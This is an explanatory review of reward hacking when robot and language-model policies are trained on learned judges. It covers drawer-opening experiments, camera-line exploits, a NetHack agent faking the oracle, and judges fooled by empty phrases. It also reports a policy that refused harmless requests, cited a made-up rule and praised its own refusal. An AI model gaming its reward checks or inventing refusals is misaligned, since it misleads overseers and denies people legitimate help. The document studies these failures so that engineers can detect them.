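The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much its errors harmed the models. A checker that accepted close answers on only one side of the correct value made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse models. The outcome depended more on how common the wrongly rewarded behaviour was at first and on whether it was compatible with a correct answer. Harmful patterns that were rare at the start tended to disappear.

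Accepting a drawer opening of 45 mm would probably resemble accepting the close answers, since a policy that gets that far has learned most of the task. Accepting the opening of the upper drawer is more like accepting "python", because an arm that pulls one handle is not pulling the other. These analogies come from arithmetic, and nobody has run the same controlled comparison on a robot with a language model as judge.

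### Which error does more harm

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), Huang, Liu and colleagues argued that false positives do more harm than false negatives. They based rewards on the similarity between images and instructions, not on written verdicts, and tested agents in the games Crafter, Minigrid and Montezuma's Revenge. Agents with these rewards scored 41% to 49% lower on average than an agent rewarded only for exploring. In Montezuma's Revenge, the similarity model rewarded falling off a cliff.

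One experiment separated the effects of missing and extra rewards by replacing the similarity model with a simulated one that could read the game's state. One version left out some of the rewards for reaching subgoals. Another rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at each of certain other places on the map. The missing rewards did less damage than the extra ones.

A second experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent has to follow a list of instructions, fetch a key and leave through a door. The agent learned with PPO, a standard algorithm, with or without a bonus for exploring. The last column shows the area under the learning curve, which is larger when the agent learns faster.

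| Rewards for following instructions | Exploration bonus | Success rate | Area under the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 0% | All runs failed |
| Perfect | No | 100% | 0.287 |
| None | Yes | 100% | 0.550 |
| Perfect | Yes | 100% | 0.608 |
| Also paid near each target | Yes | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Paid in any order | Yes | 16.7% | 0.051 |

When the agent could earn rewards in any order, it kept pursuing the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without having fetched the key. It could have earned more by completing the whole list, but it did not learn to stop taking this shortcut in the available time.

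Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only the exploration bonus as a case where every instruction reward is a false negative. Because this agent reached the door every time, they conclude that false negatives do less harm than false positives. The comparison depends heavily on the bonus. Without it, removing the instruction rewards lowered the success rate from 100% to 0%. A robot with no other guidance also needs at least some of its rewards.

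They also argue theoretically that if the reward model never overestimates how promising a state is, its errors can mislead the policy only to a limited extent. One overestimate can break this condition, and the policy may then visit overrated states more often and collect more errors. The proof compares upper bounds on the damage, so it shows that false positives can be worse than false negatives, but not that they always are.

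Their remedy, BiMI, pays only when the similarity score p(l | τ) for instruction l and behaviour τ reaches a high threshold q. It pays once per instruction and subtracts p(l), the share of recent steps on which the model judged that instruction fulfilled:

reward = max(1[p(l | τ) ≥ q] − p(l), 0)

The term 1[…] is 1 when the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. After the subtraction, the reward for an instruction that seemed fulfilled on 30% of the steps is at most 0.7. The threshold removes doubtful rewards, and the subtraction reduces rewards that come suspiciously often.

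BiMI improved the average score by 67% for one reward model and 22% for the other, but most of this came from Minigrid, where the gains were 199% and 74%. In Montezuma's Revenge they were 14% and 4%. In Crafter, scores fell by 15% and 12%, because the agent has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and the subtraction penalizes frequent successes as well as frequent mistakes. When Huang and colleagues added an exploration bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, the gains rose to 88% and 86%, so stricter rewards seem to work best when something else keeps the agent exploring.

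Later work supports this in part. Egashira and colleagues found that consistent false negatives usually delayed training, while consistent false positives could stop or reverse it. They also note that the model can't learn anything in an area where the checker rejects every answer. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, errors at constant rates don't change the final result as long as the two rates, a and b, add up to less than 1. Late in training, the theory predicts that false negatives do more harm than false positives. The share of failures eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives, where t is training time, but only in proportion to 1/t with them.

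A strict judge suits a drawer policy that rarely succeeds, as long as the judge still accepts some real successes. Once most attempts succeed, a strict judge withholds reward mainly from successful attempts, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

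## Recognising a policy that has learned to please the judge

A rising reward curve looks the same whether the robot is learning the task or learning to satisfy a mistaken judge. To distinguish the two, someone has to measure what the robot does before and after training without relying on the judge.

### Reward without a single success

Gumbsch and colleagues report the clearest case, in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg (the Assemble-Nut task). Its only reward was a yes-or-no verdict from a vision-language model. Over five training runs, this reward rose, but the arm never completed the task.

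The judge tended to output "yes" while the arm was still lifting the nut, so the policy could earn the reward without reaching the peg. The task itself was learnable, since policies trained on the simulator's success signal peaked at about 60% to 80% success on the four tasks the team used from this benchmark.

This can happen even when the judge does well when tested beforehand. Gumbsch and colleagues tested the judge on clips from three expert demonstrations of a related task, in which the arm had to move a can. It recognised every success but also accepted 26% of the clips in which the task was unfinished. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 0.87, well above the 0.77 of the best judge in FailBench, though on easier material. Yet a policy trained on its verdicts struggled to learn the task. Average accuracy over many clips is a poor guide to whether the policy can repeatedly reach a moment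 that the judge wrongly accepts.

This kind of reward hacking is easy to detect. A person who watched ten attempts at Assemble-Nut would see all of them fail, no matter how high the reward was.

### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

Reward hacking is harder to notice when the success rate also improves. Luo and colleagues showed this with the cabinet task, in which the robot has to open the middle drawer. They started with a policy trained on demonstrations. It was a diffusion policy, a network that produces movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. In 512 test attempts, it opened the middle drawer 88 times (17.2%). Another 72 attempts (14.1%) were wrong-object failures, in which it did not open the middle drawer far enough but pulled the upper one, which was already partly open, out by more than another 20 mm. The other 352 attempts failed in other ways, and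 most of them made little progress.

The researchers then trained copies of this policy for 5,040 attempts each. Some copies received Robometer's success probability at the end of each attempt as their only reward. The controls instead received the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer was open. Both groups had the same starting policy, algorithm and amount of training. Afterwards, the researchers used the simulator's record of the drawers to classify new attempts from the same 512 starting conditions. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

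| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures | All attempts that pulled out the upper drawer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer (5 runs) | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B (3 runs) | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Ground truth (5 runs) | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Both success and wrong-object failures rose in every Robometer run. With the ground-truth reward, the change in wrong-object failures was within the margin of error (±3.6 points). Robometer training produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than ground-truth training (±3.8). With three more runs for each reward, the difference over all eight was 8.3 points. Both sets of policies ended up about equally far from the starting policy, so Robometer training did not simply change the behaviour more.

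The success rate makes the Robometer policies look better than they are. Over the eight runs, success rose by 10 points, but about half of that gain came from attempts that opened the middle drawer but also pulled out the upper one. With the ground-truth reward, about three quarters of the gain came from attempts that left the upper drawer alone.

Luo and colleagues also tried Robometer's published training recipe, which rewards progress at each step and ends the attempt when the success probability exceeds 0.6. On recorded drawer attempts, 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-object failures passed that threshold. Training with the recipe raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures by 11.1.

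To find where the extra wrong-object failures came from, the researchers took a second starting policy, with a different drawer layout, and compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after Robometer training. Across five runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training had turned unproductive attempts into ones that opened a drawer, often the wrong one, rather than switching the policy from the middle drawer to the upper one.

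Robometer's own score would not have revealed the problem. In this second experiment, the score rose by 0.061 when Robometer supplied the reward and by 0.056 when the simulator did, yet the policies trained on Robometer's reward ended with 5.3 points more wrong-object failures.

### The same policies on a real arm

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one and no further training. Each row of the table covers 120 attempts.

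| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the ground-truth reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer training raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%, but the trained arm opened the wrong drawer more often than it succeeded, which an engineer counting only successes would have missed. Wrong-object failures were 14.2 percentage points more common with the Robometer reward than with the control reward, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The size of the effect on real hardware is therefore uncertain, although each of the three Robometer runs produced more of these failures than any control run.

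### How an AUROC of 0.850 hid the problem

Before training, Robometer seemed able to recognise success overall, but it was hardly better than chance at telling successes from wrong-object failures. Across all 512 of the starting policy's attempts, its AUROC was 0.850, so a randomly chosen success would outscore a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. With wrong-object failures as the only failures in the comparison, the AUROC was 0.539.

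The overall figure is a weighted average of two comparisons. Robometer ranked successes above the other failures with an AUROC of 0.914. Since 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer, that category has a weight of 72/424 = 0.17, and

overall AUROC = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Robometer's overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 if it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, because the many attempts in which the arm achieved little were easy to reject and dominated the average.

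To find out why Robometer confused the drawers, Luo and colleagues rescored the same recordings with different instructions. The table gives the average success probability for 3,584 attempts by policies before and after training, excluding other kinds of failure.

| Instruction given to Robometer | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the upper drawer instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
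| "Open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer's score depended on whether the task was opening a drawer or picking up a cup, but it did not track which drawer the instruction named. Asking for the top drawer even raised the score for opening the middle one. RoboReward-8B had the same weakness. When the instruction named the top drawer, its scores averaged 4.91 out of 5 for opening the middle drawer and 4.83 for opening the top one.

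### Why both outcomes become more common

Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-object failures on average, 0.64 against 0.61. This difference does not lead training to favour the successes and phase out the failures, which Luo and colleagues explain with a standard result about training that stays close to the initial policy.

Let p₀(i) be the probability that the initial policy produces attempt i, and r(i) the reward for that attempt. Training looks for new probabilities p(i) that maximise

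Σ p(i) r(i) − β Σ p(i) log[p(i)/p₀(i)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the policy has not changed and grows as the policy moves away from its initial version. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away, so a high β keeps the policy close to where it started.

To find the maximum, one takes the derivative with respect to each p(i), under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum,

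r(i) − β log[p(i)/p₀(i)] = constant

Solving for p(i) gives

p(i) = p₀(i) exp(r(i)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies the probability of every attempt by exp(r/β) and rescales the results.

The table applies this to the drawer figures, using β = 0.5 for illustration and treating all attempts with the same outcome as having the same score. The score of 0.18 for the other failures follows from Robometer's overall average of 0.32.

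| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Share × factor | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.618 | 29.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.476 | 22.9% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47.4% |

The products add up to 2.08, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow, while the share of other failures shrinks. In the actual Robometer runs, success reached 27.4% and wrong-object failures reached 25.0%.

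An outcome becomes more common if its factor exceeds the average factor. When β is high, this means its score has to exceed the average score of the attempts it competes with. That average is 0.32 here, and successes (0.64) and wrong-object failures (0.61) both score far above it. Because successes score only slightly higher than wrong-object failures, the ratio of successes to wrong-object failures rises only from 1.22 to 1.30. To keep wrong-object failures at 14.1%, Robometer would have had to score them at about 0.31, half of what it gave them.

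### What an outcome competes with

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace almost any other attempt, so the relevant average covered all of them. In a second task, the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position. When it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the red cube, so the two kinds of stack competed directly.

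Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was. When a decoy of almost the same red stood in that position, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct stacks 0.55. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that decoy stacks would increase, and the share of attempts ending in one rose from 20% to 69%. When they swapped the cubes, they predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero. Their prediction for a third arrangement, which also used a blue decoy, was correct too. The same judge can therefore be safe or harmful with the same objects, depending on their positions.

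Strong optimisation can produce a different pattern, because as β falls, the highest-scoring attempts dominate training and average scores matter less. In a simpler drawer experiment, the policy stayed fixed, and training only chose among 24 noise patterns that steered it. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. With the ground-truth reward, the same set-up reached 54 successes. In this case, measuring the success rate would have revealed the problem.

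The formula predicts the direction of change better than its size. It only accounts for existing behaviour becoming more or less common, whereas training can also create new behaviour. For policies trained on a classifier of labelled drawer outcomes, it predicted that success would rise by 33 points, but the measured rise was 16. With the ground-truth reward, it predicted a small fall in wrong-object failures, but they rose slightly.

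*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) reports another departure from the formula, which says that if two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. The experiment trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, the wrong answers had about 13% of the total probability of rewarded answers. When each wrong answer was rewarded on only one problem, that share fell to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was rewarded on every problem, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs. At a higher learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points.

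This happens because all the problems share the network's parameters, so when the checker rejects an answer on one problem, that answer becomes less likely on the others too. A robot policy that learns many tasks also shares its parameters among them. It might unlearn a mistake that the judge accepts for only one cabinet but keep one that the judge accepts everywhere, such as doing the right action to the wrong object. This is an inference from arithmetic problems. The drawer policies learned only one task, so they don't test it.

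### Lining up with the camera

A policy can also exploit what the camera cannot show. In a 2025 student project at Stanford University, a simulated arm had to move its gripper to a red target. The judge, a general vision-language model called Gemma-3 27B, received an image of the scene and output a number that was used as the reward.

Before training, the students compared these rewards with the true distance to the target. When the gripper and the target lay in a plane parallel to the image, a higher reward usually meant a smaller distance (a correlation of 0.6 with closeness). When one was in front of the other from the camera's view, the correlation was −0.2, so the judge could not distinguish a gripper near the target from one merely in line with it.

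The trained policy exploited this. In 100 test attempts with random targets, more than 80% of the final gripper positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight. The gripper appeared to be at the target in the image, but it got close enough to succeed in only 7% of attempts. The students also trained a policy with the camera in front of the scene for half the simulated robots and at the side for the other half. The clustering disappeared and success rose to 41%, which supports their explanation that the fixed viewpoint caused the behaviour. However, they looked for reward hacking only in this task, and slow training limited them to a few runs.

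A policy can fool even a judge that sees more than one image. If the camera faces the cabinet, the drawer slides straight towards the camera, and a gripper in front of the handle can look much like one holding it. An engineer can check for this by plotting where the gripper ends up relative to the target. The camera's position should not affect where the gripper ends up if the policy has learned the task, so a cluster along the camera's line of sight is a warning sign. So is a success rate that drops when a person judges the same attempts from another angle.

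### Two good rewards that go wrong together

Motif rewards a NetHack-playing agent for game messages that Llama 2 prefers, and this reward helped the agent to exploit a different one. Klissarov and colleagues gave the agent the task of finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level of the dungeon. The game environment gave the agent 50 points for standing near the oracle. When trained on both rewards, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

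But it almost never left the first level. The agent had learned to do the following:

1. Survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appears, one of hundreds of kinds of monster in the game.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which makes the character hallucinate.
3. Find another monster and avoid attacking it, even if it attacks.
4. Wait while the hallucination changes how that monster looks, until it looks like the oracle.

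The environment's program checked only whether a nearby character looked like the oracle, so it counted the task as complete.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition": two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone lead to misaligned behaviour when an agent optimises their sum. An agent trained only on the environment's reward did not find the trick, plausibly because it lacked the skills to survive long enough. Motif's reward taught those skills, and the agent then used them to exploit a flaw in the environment's reward. This can happen even when the judge's verdicts are correct.

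The agent's behaviour also depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. When the prompt was reworded with nearly the same meaning, the agent went down into the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. An engineer who had tested only the reworded prompt would have found nothing wrong.

Many robot systems, including Lafite-RL, add verdicts to a second reward. Suppose this second reward comes from a switch inside the cabinet that reports success when the middle drawer moves, but also when something shakes the cabinet hard. An arm that rarely touches the cabinet will not learn to exploit this fault. If the verdicts reward it for reaching and gripping the handle, it could get close enough to learn to shake the cabinet. Testing the switch and the judge separately would not reveal the problem, so the engineer has to examine a policy trained on both.

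### When the agent's own words reach the judge

The drawer policy outputs only movements, and a camera or a separate program records what it did. A robot that talks or writes a report of its work can also influence the verdict through its words, if the judge reads them.

In studies of language models, very little text has been enough to win a judge's approval. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that decide whether an answer is correct and found that they could approve stray symbols or a generic opening phrase with no answer after it. Policies can learn to exploit this flaw. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, describes a training experiment in which 94% of the model's outputs became the same empty opening phrase. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into blank answers.

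A judge's weakness does not reveal which phrase a policy will use. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on maths problems with another model's verdicts as the only reward. They found that they could predict the first empty pattern it would exploit by multiplying two numbers:

exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

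The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the study's 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure came first, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. These patterns were so rare in the original model (19 in about 175,000 answers) that the researchers had to add them to its earlier training data. The experiment therefore shows which pattern comes first when the policy already produces several, but not how often exploitation would begin without that addition.

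It also occurred only on hard problems. When correct answers are rare, an empty answer that the judge accepts may be the only rewarded one in its group, and GRPO then gives it a large advantage. The drawer task is similar in both respects, since the initial policy fails most of the time and 14% of its attempts already open the wrong drawer.

A more capable judge may not solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to follow instructions, using smaller models as judges and a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, every policy eventually earned high rewards from its judge while its scores from the reference model fell. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the decline.

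With judges that reasoned first, the reference scores kept rising, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the strongest policy was refusing harmless requests. It cited a rule it had made up and added a note that praised the refusal. The same tactic also won about 90% of comparisons in a creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1. The judges' accuracy did not predict this, since a reasoning judge and a non-reasoning one agreed about equally well with the reference model but led to very different results.

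A second language model may not reveal that a robot has learned to please the first. In this experiment, the behaviour that fooled the first judge also fooled GPT-4.1, even though the policy had never trained against it. A sensor reading or a person watching the attempt is a better check because either is less likely to be wrong in the same way.

### Telling reward hacking from honest error

A wrong verdict alone is not evidence of reward hacking. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a video that ended with a toy monkey held above the towel it belonged on. This was an error in the judge, but the video cannot show whether any policy had learned to cause such errors.

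A scoring error becomes part of reward hacking when training on the scores makes the overrated behaviour more common. Robometer already overrated the 72 wrong-object failures before training began, but these were ordinary scoring errors, because the policy had learned the behaviour from demonstrations. Training on Robometer's scores then made that behaviour more common.

Lyu and colleagues built this distinction into their measurements. They tracked the share of outputs that were wrong but that the judge accepted, and subtracted the share at the start of training. They counted a pattern as exploited only if its share had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. A judge that makes many errors at the start therefore counts as hacked only if the policy starts producing more of the outputs it wrongly accepts. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026),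 a study of models that process images and text, likewise measures a "newly rewarded failure rate".

A rise does not prove that the judge caused it, though, because a robot that gets better at pulling handles may sometimes pull the wrong one, whatever the reward. The drawer experiment can separate these effects because it includes a control trained with the ground-truth reward. Before training, 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer. If that proportion had stayed the same while success rose to 27.4%, wrong-object failures would have dropped from 14.1% of all attempts to 12.3%. They ended at 15.7% with the ground-truth reward and 25.0% with Robometer. The difference of about 9 points between the two rewards is the part due to the judge's scores.

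A policy cannot exploit random errors, because no behaviour makes them more likely. Such errors mostly slowed learning in the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed and in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

An engineer can count an outcome before and after training only if they know it exists. Luo and colleagues had defined wrong-object failures in advance, but a policy may learn a behaviour that nobody has thought of. Watching the highest-scoring attempts is a quick way to find candidates. In the experiment with the second starting policy, wrong-object failures made up 17% of nearly 21,000 recorded attempts, but 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest. A random sample of 16 would have contained about three.

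A policy that passes the test at one checkpoint can fail at the next, so the engineer has to repeat the count for as long as training continues. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, scores from the reference model improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose quickly, probably because the policies had found their strategy. In some of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy began to exploit one pattern, and a second later replaced it.
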